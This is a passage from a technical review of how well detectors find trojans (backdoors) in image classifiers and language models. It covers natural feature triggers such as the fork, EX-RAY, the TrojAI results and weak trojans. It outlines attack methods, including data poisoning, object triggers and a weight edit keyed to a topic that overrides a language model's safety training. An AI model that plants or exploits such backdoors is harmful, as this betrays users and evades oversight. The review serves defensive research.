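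*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more extreme case, a classifier designed to report whether a picture contains a certain backdoor pattern. A clean network designed for this task gives the same answer whenever the pattern is present, just as a trojaned network does.

The argument implies that every detector depends on an assumption and will miss attacks that break that assumption, not that detection always fails. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in existing defences. The last column of the table is inferred from how Casper and colleagues planted the fork trojan.

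| Assumption | How an attack can break it | Does it hold for the fork trojan? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network | The attacker designs them to blend in | Probably, since dinner plates differ from insects |
| The trigger has a limited size or shape | The attacker uses an object such as a hat | No |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct | Probably, since the labels are wrong |
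| Common features are enough for good accuracy, where "common" means in more examples than the attacker can poison | Real datasets need rare features too | Doubtful, since the attack used about 870 photographs and an average class has 1,300 |

The two assumptions that probably hold both concern the training examples. Someone who has only the finished network can't use them.

### Is the planted trigger the strongest feature?

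Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they imagine training many networks on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on unseen examples with a feature when the training data contained k examples with it. (The output measures how clearly the network prefers the example's given label.) The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

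s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that

s(αp) for the trigger ≥ δ + s(αp) for any other feature found in p examples,

where δ is a positive margin and α is the share of the data that each network sees, usually one half.

The reasoning is that a trigger has no effect before the poisoning and a large effect after it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

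They tested the assumption with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained 100,000 networks for each attack. For seven attacks, the estimated strengths separated poisoned examples from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. The eighth, one of the most effective attacks, had a ROC-AUC of 0.61. Networks had already learned its trigger fully from half of the data, so another poisoned example added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99.

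A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily violate the assumption. One of the eight attacks only lowered accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 87% to 76%, and its ROC-AUC was still 0.999.

The fork trojan is a harder case because ImageNet has many more small classes. About 870 relabelled photographs raised the attack success rate from roughly zero to 30.8%, an average of 0.035 percentage points per photograph. A normal class with 870 photographs that the network learned to recognise 75% of the time would gain 0.086 points per photograph, more than twice as much. On this rough measure, many natural features are stronger than the fork trigger. The comparison is only a reason for doubt, because it uses average gains rather than the gain at one point and does not account for Casper and colleagues having fine-tuned a trained network. In CIFAR-10, each class has 5,000 training photographs,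 so a natural feature found in 750 of them adds little to what the network learns from the rest. This may be why planted triggers stood out so clearly there.

### Unplanted flaws can be stronger

Strength also doesn't reliably distinguish planted triggers from natural flaws across different networks. Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that makes VGG16, an untampered ImageNet network, give one chosen label to 93.8% of the validation images. The planted fork trojan works a third as often.

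Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability without mentioning intent. The network must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and one fixed change must make it give the target label to most inputs of the victim class without altering what a person would call the picture. The VGG16 patch meets this definition, but the fork does not because its success rate is only 30.8%.

Tao and colleagues found 315 such vulnerabilities in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners for planted trojans found 65. However, the total depends on which changes to a picture count as vulnerabilities. One type replaces half of the picture with part of another, and on CIFAR-10 it worked 99.95% of the time on average. Tao and colleagues call this unsurprising, and a person might also label a picture that is half aeroplane as an aeroplane.

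Testing a trigger on other networks may help tell the two kinds of flaw apart. Researchers built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures, where most still worked more than 70% of the time. They concluded that the flaws come mainly from the dataset. A trigger that works on many independently trained networks therefore probably exploits a flaw the networks learned by themselves, while one that works on a single network is more likely to have been planted. This test would fail if the attacker had poisoned a public dataset that all the networks shared.

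### How many clean networks look trojaned?

For each round, TrojAI's analysts took each team's best submission and listed the clean test networks that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 7% (126 of 1,730) over all 12.

The analysts called these networks "natural vulnerability candidates" because they had not shown that the networks contained any trigger-like weakness. They compared the candidates' training settings with those of other clean networks. In some rounds, the candidates had undergone more adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately disturbed inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of the candidates had been trained on a dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. That dataset may cause real weaknesses, or the detectors may generalise badly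 to networks trained on it.

A detector can raise a false alarm for reasons unrelated to any trigger-like weakness. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The detector's published false-alarm rate was based only on models trained with one recipe. Rescaling the changes in the models' weights removed both false alarms.

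Counts also vary with the detector. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean training networks in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers, while the analysts found only two candidates among that round's 72 clean test networks. The 40% figure matches the number of clean networks that one scanner flagged when its patches were limited to 900 pixels. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400. The analysts counted only networks that fooled at least half of the teams' best detectors, and some of those detectors filtered out natural triggers.

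### Optimised patches on clean and trojaned networks

TrojAI's analysts looked for actual weaknesses in the traffic-sign networks of the September 2022 round by optimising patches for them. The patches were large, medium or small, and sat either on the sign or in the background. Small patches on the sign most resembled the polygons that the test team had planted.

The patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned networks, except that some small ones worked unusually well on trojaned networks. Many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. For source classes that had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches with an attack success rate above 80% led to the same wrong label as that trigger. The difference between clean and trojaned networks disappeared once the analysts removed the patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. None of the remaining small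 patches on the sign had a success rate above 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The patch's content mattered as well as its position. Patches of random noise, plain black patches and pictures of unfamiliar signs did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign doesn't by itself explain the effect.

The analysts concluded that natural vulnerabilities were a different class of attack and did not appear to distort the programme's scores. The evidence for the second conclusion is limited, because only one of the 108 clean test networks in this round was a candidate. The rounds in which detectors wrongly flagged 10% or more of clean networks would have been a better test.

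A cut-off at 80% attack success would also fail on natural feature trojans. It would classify all eight in the SaTML benchmark as natural vulnerabilities, because their attack success rates are below 43%.

### Measuring the effect of a background feature

Patches don't cover flaws like the association between forks and food, where the feature is part of the scene. TrojAI's analysts give the example of a system for labelling aerial photographs that learns to associate playing fields with schools, and then mistakes a military base with a football pitch for a school. An opponent who knew this could build a pitch at a base to get the base labelled as a school.

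They measure such a weakness by its average causal effect on errors:

effect = E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y].

Here M is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, Y is the correct class, and Z is a background attribute, such as whether there is a pitch. The notation do(Z = z) means changing the attribute deliberately while keeping the class the same. The analysts assume that background attributes are independent of the class and of one another. In that case the effect is just the difference between the error rates of two groups of pictures, p and p′, and they can test it with

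score = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where n and n′ are the numbers of pictures in the groups and p* is the error rate of both groups combined. A network's overall score is the largest one over all classes and attributes.

In a trial, a network fine-tuned to classify satellite images into about 60 kinds of site reached 67% accuracy. For military facilities, comparing pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others gave a score of −14.3. Comparing five neighbouring map zones (36 to 40) with the rest of the world gave −15.5, and the network made fewer errors inside those zones.

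These scores show that the differences are real, but not how large they are. The same difference, between error rates of 28% and 30%, scores about 3 with 10,000 pictures in each group and about 14 with 200,000. The two findings may also have a single cause. Imaging satellites often pass overhead mid-morning, and 8:00 universal time is mid to late morning in zones 36 to 40, which run from about Cairo to eastern Iran. If the dataset records universal time, the hour partly indicates the place, and the independence assumption fails.

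For a fork, Z would record whether one is in the picture. The score could then show that forks cause errors, if somebody had thought of forks and labelled enough pictures. The score would be the same whether the errors came from poisoning or from a quirk of the data. The analysts suggested checking whether networks with high scores also cause more false alarms, but left that for future work.

### Comparing the trigger with the target class

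EX-RAY, a method by Liu and colleagues, uses a few clean pictures of each class to separate planted triggers from natural ones. It assumes that natural triggers usually contain features of the target class. In one of their examples, a patch showing the eye and beak of a junco makes an untampered network label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

An existing scanner first finds a trigger that turns a victim class into a target class. EX-RAY then looks for the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the two classes. If the program swaps these features between a picture of each class, the network's two answers must swap as well. It finds a second set in the same way, comparing victim pictures with and without the trigger. Each set is a list of weights between 0 and 1, M₁ and M₂, and the trigger counts as natural if

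Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

so that the overlap is more than a fraction β of the smaller set. A trigger also counts as natural if each set can do the other's job in the swapping test.

On TrojAI's second round, with polygon triggers, EX-RAY reduced a scanner's false alarms on 552 clean networks from 218 to 19, but it also reduced the number of trojaned networks found from 254 to 198 out of 276. The drop in false alarms matters most when trojans are rare. If 1 network in 100 had a trojan, only about 2% of the scanner's original alarms would be correct, compared with about 17% after EX-RAY.

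EX-RAY has also worked on triggers made of natural objects. A small test used 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks and five trojaned to respond to two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a car and an aeroplane. The scanner alone flagged all 25 networks. With EX-RAY, it still flagged all five trojaned networks but only four of the clean ones.

EX-RAY should recognize the fork trojan as planted, because a fork has little in common with a cicada, the target class. They differ this much partly because Casper and colleagues chose the target classes at random. An attacker could instead relabel photographs of forks as "plate", and EX-RAY would probably dismiss the trigger as natural. Liu and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which the planted trigger was a red polygon and the target class differed from the victim class mainly by its red border.

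*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) applies a similar idea during the search for a trigger by suppressing the ordinary features of the suspected target class. This should help detect weak trojans, whose signal those features can hide. The method has the same weakness as EX-RAY when the trigger resembles the target class.

### False alarm or true find?

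SNAFUE, which searches existing photographs for triggers, found flaws in an ImageNet network that nobody had tampered with. Casper and colleagues report that the network tends to answer "carton" when a cat is pasted onto a picture of an envelope, "tricycle" when young children are pasted onto a tandem bicycle, and "killer whale" when black and white birds are pasted onto other pictures. They attribute the first two errors to biases in the dataset, and the third to the network having learned similar internal representations for different things.

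SNAFUE searched 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, and for 963 of them it found a photograph that succeeded at least half the time. Its success rates aren't directly comparable with the fork trojan's 30.8%, because the fork trojan works on any class and SNAFUE selected its best photographs from hundreds.

Suppose a detector reports the cat as a trigger for "carton". If the user wants to know whether somebody tampered with the network, this is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues take this view. They consider natural triggers inevitable between similar classes and don't think the network's makers should be blamed for them. They argue that a user can work around such flaws but should not use a sabotaged network. They also found natural triggers harder to remove. After the same repair procedure on ten CIFAR-10 networks, the smallest patch that still worked had grown by 78 pixels for planted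 triggers but only 34 for natural ones.

If the user wants to know whether the network is safe to use, the cat counts as a correct detection. A mail-sorting machine would misread the envelope whatever the cause, and an attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit it without poisoning anything. Tao and colleagues take this view, as does *Isolate Trigger* (2025). That paper describes finding triggers with attack success rates of 74% to 90% in three clean networks, then repairing the networks to bring the rates below 0.3%.

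Whether a flaw was planted still matters, because a planted trojan is evidence about the supplier. Someone who has planted one may have planted others and may have chosen the most harmful target class. A flaw the network learned by itself, such as classifying an envelope as a carton when a cat is in the image, is no such evidence about whoever trained it. A useful detector would still report both kinds of flaw. Determining whether a flaw was planted is a separate task that may require the training data or a clean reference model.

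### Natural flaws in the SaTML competition

The SaTML organisers scored no clean networks and counted only planted triggers as correct. Nguyen's answer, "boxing gloves", therefore counted as wrong, even if boxing gloves do make the network more likely to answer "punching bag". The organisers could have tested this by pasting boxing gloves into other pictures.

The secret-trigger count therefore measures how well contestants found planted triggers among ones the network learned by itself, rather than how often their methods revealed something true about the network. This favours RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, because they compare the network with a clean one, which cancels out most of the associations that both share.

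The organisers could have measured false alarms even without a clean network. The 16 trojans have 16 different target classes, which leaves 984 untargeted ImageNet classes in the same network. The organisers could give contestants a mixture of targeted and untargeted classes and ask them to name a trigger or answer "none" for each. If a contestant named an object for an untargeted class, the organisers could test that object on photographs to separate real flaws in the network from artefacts of the method.

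## Does success carry over to a network of unknown history?

Someone who downloads an image classifier often gets little more than a file of weights. Contestants in the SaTML competition had several other aids. The competition's results don't show how well a defender would do without them, but other research has tested what happens when some of them are missing.

### What contestants had and a defender may lack

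| Aid | Methods that relied on it | Position of someone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there are trojans | All | "No trojan" becomes a possible answer |
| The target classes | All | Up to 1,000 classes to search |
| The type of trojan | RFLA-Gen2, TABOR | Several kinds of search for each class |
| The weights | All | Can only submit pictures and read the answers |
| A clean reference model | RFLA-Gen2, TextCAVs | Hard to separate planted associations from normal ones |
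| Common triggers with simple names | TextCAVs and FEUD most, then SNAFUE and the methods that use BigGAN | The trigger may be missing from the word list, photo collection or generator |

RFLA-Gen2's developers could apply its separate check for natural triggers because they knew which triggers were natural. In the original benchmark, Casper and colleagues used similar knowledge when they retuned TABOR for style trojans. For class-universal trojans, they also optimised patches on pictures of the right source class. A defender who suspected the label "orangutan" would have no reason to start with pictures of wallets. Knowing the source class made no difference for the natural triggers, which are all universal.

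Searching all 1,000 classes would be practical for some methods. SNAFUE makes ten adversarial patches per target class and trains each on 64 batches of 32 pictures. For 1,000 classes, that comes to about 20 million pictures, or 16 passes through ImageNet's training set. TextCAVs needs only a few multiplications for each extra class and word. FEUD would take more preparation, because Moore and Shriver's code requires five typical pictures of each target class, and someone would have to supply all 5,000. Methods that also search over source classes need far more searches. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector called FeatureRE that tries every pair of source and target class, which would mean 999,000 searches.

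Looking at the results would take longer than computing them. At ten images per class, someone would have to judge 10,000 images. If a method produced a convincing but wrong object for 5% of the 984 classes with no planted trigger, the user would have about 49 false leads to sort from the 16 trojans.

None of the methods works without the weights, since each needs gradients or internal activations. But a tester without the weights can still find natural triggers by running the network on photographs of everyday objects. The fork trojan works 30.8% of the time, so ten photographs with forks have a 97% chance of producing at least one "cicada" label (1 − 0.692¹⁰). For the chair trojan, the weakest of the eight, the chance is 86%. Testing 30 photographs for each of COCO's 80 categories would take 2,400 queries, and the tester could expect the network to label about five of the 30 chairs "coho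 salmon". The tester wouldn't need to know the target class or have a clean model. The approach fails if the trigger isn't on the tester's list, and it can't find a smiley patch.

### How much would the detector's categories have given away?

The organisers kept the name of their object detector secret, but a contestant could have guessed that it used COCO's 80 categories. Casper and colleagues had said they avoided ImageNet classes, which rules out about 25 of the 80, such as zebra, toaster and umbrella. Excluding the four public triggers as well leaves around 50 candidates for each secret trigger.

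If a contestant would otherwise have considered 1,000 everyday objects, finding the right one would take about ten yes-or-no questions. With the category list narrowing the options to 50, it would take between five and six. The list would therefore provide a little over 40% of the information needed to identify the object, and the contestant would have to get the rest from the network.

The guesses suggest that most contestants didn't use the list. "Barrel", "basket", "boxing gloves" and "Christmas tree" are not COCO categories. "Barrel" is an ImageNet class, as are "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", the two loose answers the organisers accepted, so a contestant carefully eliminating candidates would have avoided all three. Nicolson is the only contestant whose four answers all match COCO's names, but they are also the plainest names for the objects.

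The triggers were common things with short names, which probably helped contestants more. A caption or a word list can easily include "carrot". If the trigger were a type of hinge, FEUD's captioning tool might call it "a metal object", and the diffusion model would then draw some other metal object.

### What is a clean reference model worth?

Two contestants named all four secret triggers, and they were also the only two who compared the network with a clean one. This result is merely suggestive, because those two would have been the top two one time in ten even if the comparison made no difference. The comparison could plausibly help by filtering out irrelevant concepts. Casper and colleagues explain that a TextCAVs user can discard these by hand, using expert knowledge, and that Nicolson used the clean network to automate this step.

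The benchmark suits such comparisons unusually well. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the network for two epochs on ImageNet, the dataset it was already trained on, so the trojans probably account for most of the important differences from the original. A company that fine-tunes a public network for its own products would change many associations for good reasons, and a comparison would show those changes too.

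Someone who has a clean model for comparison may not need an interpretability method to find a natural trigger. If 1 in 1,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs contains a detectable fork, as in the training set, the trojaned network should label about ten photographs "cicada" because of the fork. The same estimate gives between 6 and 13 photographs for each secret trigger. The trojaned network makes about 1,450 more errors than the clean one, or one or two per class on average, so ten new "cicadas" should be noticeable, and most of those photographs would show a visible fork. Even without the clean model, photographs of meals would stand out among those the network labels "cicada".

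The rules allowed this shortcut, since contestants could use any means, but no entry's description mentions it. RFLA-Gen2 comes closest, because it looks for classes that only the trojaned network confuses with the target. The shortcut works only if the trigger is fairly common. If the trigger were an object that appears in 1 photograph in 50,000, the validation set would probably contain no case of the trojan working.

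The TrojAI programme trained its networks from scratch wherever it could, to make the problem harder and more realistic. Reese and colleagues were concerned about people who download a public model, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload it again under a similar name. The original is still available, so a defender can study how the weights changed. Reese and colleagues judge that fine-tuning many networks from one source makes detection "significantly easier", because the networks stay similar to the source and any odd change stands out. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights and end up with very different ones, even if they behave alike.

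They give no figure for the difference, and the programme's results show that its size depends on the detection method. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, benefits most from a common source. Trigger inversion works without a common source, and had ROC-AUCs above 0.9 on image classifiers with edited triggers. A common source doesn't guarantee success. Every TrojAI language-model round used fine-tuned models, yet detectors' scores fell from perfect in April 2024 to below 0.6 in October.

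RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs might work with a less closely related reference network, because neither compares weights directly. RFLA-Gen2 compares predictions, and TextCAVs compares how sensitive each network is to a concept, so any clean ImageNet classifier could serve as the reference. But two clean networks trained separately also have different quirks, and nobody has measured how often those differences would hide a natural trigger. Researchers could start by running TextCAVs on pairs of clean networks to see how large the differences normally are.

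A defender without a reference network can try to make one. Reese and colleagues name distillation as one of the most successful techniques for judging a single model with little data. The defender trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect one and tests whether they differ from it more than students of a clean network would. This makes sense for a pasted trigger, because ordinary training pictures don't contain the patch, so the students never learn what it does. But if the trigger is a fork and the training pictures include dinner plates, the suspect network will label some of them "cicada", and the students will learn to do the same. To prevent this, the defender would have to keep forks out of the pictures without knowing that forks are the trigger.

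### Can detectors find weak trojans?

Most tests of detectors leave out trojans as weak as the ones in the SaTML benchmark. In some rounds, TrojAI's organisers rejected networks whose trojans fell below a minimum strength. Reese and colleagues later report how existing detectors performed when the test team ran them on the rejected networks.

The first test used language models from a question-answering round of August 2023. Trojan strength was measured by F1, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the model's answers match the attacker's when the trigger is present. The official round required an F1 above 0.75. The models it rejected had normal accuracy on clean questions but mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, and none above 0.6. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024. Most did slightly worse on the weak trojans, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.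 Detectors with high scores on strong trojans did not lose noticeably more than the others, which suggests that they had not simply learned to recognise strong ones.

The second test used the large language models of April 2024. Four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the official round. On 12 models with weaker trojans, their scores varied widely, and the worst was about the same as guessing. The official round also had only 12 models, so the exact scores in both cases are uncertain. "Weak" was defined broadly, to mean that every trigger in the model had an attack success rate below 95%. By that standard, three of the eight patch and style trojans in the SaTML benchmark would be weak. The test shows that a perfect detector can fail after what looks like a modest change in the trojans, but it doesn't show how steeply performance falls as trojans get weaker.

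The trojans in the question-answering models are closer in strength to the natural image trojans, which work on 18% to 43% of images. If image detectors behaved like those for question answering, a trojan's weakness alone would make them only slightly less successful. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on natural image triggers. How weakness affects interpretability methods is also an open question, since the SaTML benchmark has only weak natural triggers and strong patches.

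Reese and colleagues point out that a trojan with a low success rate may still serve an attacker's purpose if the trigger appears many times or the model has many users. Such a trojan also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. The ten fork photographs that would probably reveal it to a tester would be equally likely to trigger it for a customer.

### From pasted patterns to real objects

Detectors often rely on an assumption about the trigger's form, and they can fail badly when that assumption is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested TABOR on an attack called WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a pattern. TABOR correctly classified 55% of 20 networks trained on handwritten digits, half of them trojaned. On 20 traffic-sign networks it correctly classified 50%, no better than random guessing. Their own method, FeatureRE, correctly classified 90% of each set.

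FeatureRE assumes that the trigger produces a fixed pattern inside the network, and that this pattern leads to the target class whatever else the picture shows. It doesn't require the trigger to be a fixed pattern in the picture itself. These assumptions fit a warp or a colour filter that nearly always works, but they fit the fork less well, since the network's response to a fork clearly depends on the rest of the photograph. FeatureRE also reports a trojan only if its reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time. A reconstruction can be stronger than the planted trigger, so one for the fork trojan might still exceed that threshold, but none of the seven attacks Wang and colleagues tested uses a natural object as its trigger.

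An attacker can also train a network on edited pictures and then activate the trojan with a real object, such as a red flower in front of the camera. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of object and the editing in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. A language model suggests an object, such as the flower, that would look natural in every class of the dataset. An image-editing model adds it to each photograph in a suitable place, and a third model checks that the result looks natural.

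These flowers vary from picture to picture, as forks do. According to Wang and colleagues, a trigger that looks the same in every picture is easier for defences such as Neural Cleanse to detect. Abbasi and colleagues write that screening a network's inputs with filters or patch removal often fails against semantic triggers, because such triggers match the patterns of natural data.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that researchers have done so little with objects already in a dataset because an attacker who doesn't edit pictures can use only existing photographs, and can't control their number or variety. Anyone testing a detector faces the same shortage. EX-RAY's trial on five trojaned CIFAR-10 networks, each responding to a pair of natural objects, is a rare exception. Automatic editing could supply hundreds of networks with object triggers with little effort, though a detector might then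 learn to spot traces of the editing.

Detectors have picked up on traces of this kind before. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an entrant found a loophole in the detection track's networks. The organisers responded with *Addition to the competition rules*, which bans clues such as a leftover counter of how many batches a network has trained on. A detector that read the counter could have done very well in the contest but failed on networks from anywhere else.

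### Do the methods work on other network designs?

The SaTML benchmark tested methods for finding triggers on one ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers. It adds that defences designed for transformers have mostly looked for unusual attention and work well only for patches. *DetectViT* (2026), a more recent detector of this kind, compares a transformer's attention heads, the units that each carry out their own version of attention. It can't run on a ResNet-50 because a ResNet-50 has no attention heads.

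Karayalçin and colleagues studied how transformers represent a trigger. They took pairs of pictures that differed only in the trigger and averaged the difference in the network's internal activity, which gave one direction per network. Removing that direction from the weights reduced the average attack success rate across 33 networks from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The trojan therefore depends largely on a single direction, at least for the attacks they tested.

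They acknowledge that this isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing the trigger. The pairs would also be hard to make for a fork, because the fork was already in the photograph and someone would have to edit it out to get the matching picture. Their averages also leave out networks in which the attack worked less than 90% of the time, a cutoff that would exclude every natural trojan in the SaTML benchmark.

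For triggers that look the same in every picture, adding the direction to all the squares set off the trojan even in the earliest layers. This worked less well in the early layers for triggers that change from picture to picture. A natural object such as a fork would presumably behave more like the changing triggers, since its shape and position vary, but none of the attacks in the study uses one. Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a way to detect trojans from a transformer's weights alone, but only for stealthy triggers such as WaNet's.

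The competition's methods could probably run on a transformer. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 need only gradients and predictions, and TextCAVs and SNAFUE could use activations from a transformer's last layer. Nobody seems to have published scores for these methods on a transformer, with natural triggers or any other kind.

TrojAI's analysts found that detectors often worked on well-known architectures and datasets, but that teams did poorly on newer architectures. Training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, had a large effect on accuracy, and the user of a network of unknown history doesn't know them. In a round on agents trained to move through simulated environments, detectors classified 95% of the shallow networks correctly but only 84% of the deeper ones.

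NIST's *object detection feb2023*, a TrojAI round, tests how detectors adapt to synthetic and aerial images. It uses three network designs, including a transformer called DETR. The best trigger-inversion score was 0.93, slightly below the 0.96 in the earlier object-detection round on everyday photographs, but the team had the chance to adapt its detector to the new round. When TrojAI's test team ran unmodified detectors on other image rounds, many did poorly. Together, these results suggest that a technique can work in a new domain if experts have time and example networks to retune it.

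### Language models and triggers that are topics

Moving a technique from images to language takes even more work. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique for one domain often fails in another, and that transferring even the general idea took teams substantial effort.

A successful method can be specific to one kind of model. BAIT, for example, detects trojans in language models by searching for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the second unusually likely, and so on to the end. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first and checks for such a chain. On 125 models, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It also scored 1.00 on a revised version of a TrojAI round without retuning, so it transfers between similar collections of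 models. This check doesn't work on an image classifier, because its output is a single label and there is no sequence of words to check.

In language models, the closest equivalent of a natural feature trojan is one triggered by a topic. Reese and colleagues describe how Grimes and colleagues planted such trojans by editing a model's weights. The technique treats one layer as a lookup table, in which an internal pattern (the key) retrieves another (the value) that steers the output. Earlier attacks took the key from rare words, but Grimes and colleagues took it from a concept, such as computer science, and chose a value that overrode the model's safety training. Anyone who asks about programming may then set off the trojan, just as anyone who uploads a photo of a meal may set off a natural feature trojan in an image network.

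Here there is no single trigger phrase to search for, and no fixed target text for BAIT to find. Reese and colleagues go further and write that such abstract triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. They give no detection rates for topic triggers, so their claim is a judgement about how the methods work. An approach like TextCAVs, which tests a list of named concepts, looks better suited in principle, because the list could include "computer science" as easily as "fork".

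### Is finding trojans a "basic sanity check"?

A sanity check is a test that any sound method should pass, and passing it proves little. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes finding trojans as a sanity check, but on the benchmark's website Casper and colleagues call it "a challenging debugging task of practical interest". The first description implies that trojans are easier to find than real faults, while the second implies that finding them is hard enough to be a useful test in itself.

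Casper and colleagues (2023) concede that planted trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because the association between trigger and answer is unusually strong. If so, a method that fails on planted trojans is unlikely to find real faults. Casper and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because their benchmark has only 12 trojans and one style of question.

The concession applies much more to patches than to natural objects. A smiley patch that works 96% of the time is unlike most faults that a network picks up by accident. The fork trojan is weak, its trigger varies in appearance, and everything else in the photograph also affects the network's output. Casper and colleagues say that natural feature trojans may be the most realistic of the three types. So success on a natural trigger is better evidence about real debugging than success on a patch.

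Finding a planted trojan is still easier in one important respect, because the trigger and the randomly chosen target class are unrelated. FEUD, RFLA-Gen2 and SNAFUE all use this by penalising or excluding candidates that resemble the target. Real confusions often involve related things. For example, SNAFUE found that young children in an image make an ordinary network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Children probably appear in many photographs of tricycles, so a strict filter against anything typical of tricycles could throw out the correct explanation.

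The secret-trigger challenge was also harder than debugging because each trojan had only one right answer, whereas someone debugging a network can use any real fault they find. SNAFUE's results show how much this matters. Before the competition, Casper and colleagues collected all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of from earlier work. In these attacks, people had combined ordinary images to fool the network. Casper and colleagues gave SNAFUE the source and target classes and ran it on an untampered ResNet-18. It found photographs that worked for all nine, and in most cases these showed features similar to the ones people had identified. In the competition, however, Nguyen named only one of the four secret triggers using SNAFUE.

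The two tasks differ in too many ways to show which is easier. Three of the nine attacks came from Casper's own earlier work with a closely related method, and SNAFUE was also given both classes. But a method that did well on real faults did badly on planted ones, which is the opposite of what a sanity check should produce. Researchers could test whether success carries over by running all the competition's methods on the nine known attacks and comparing the ranking with the one for natural trojans.
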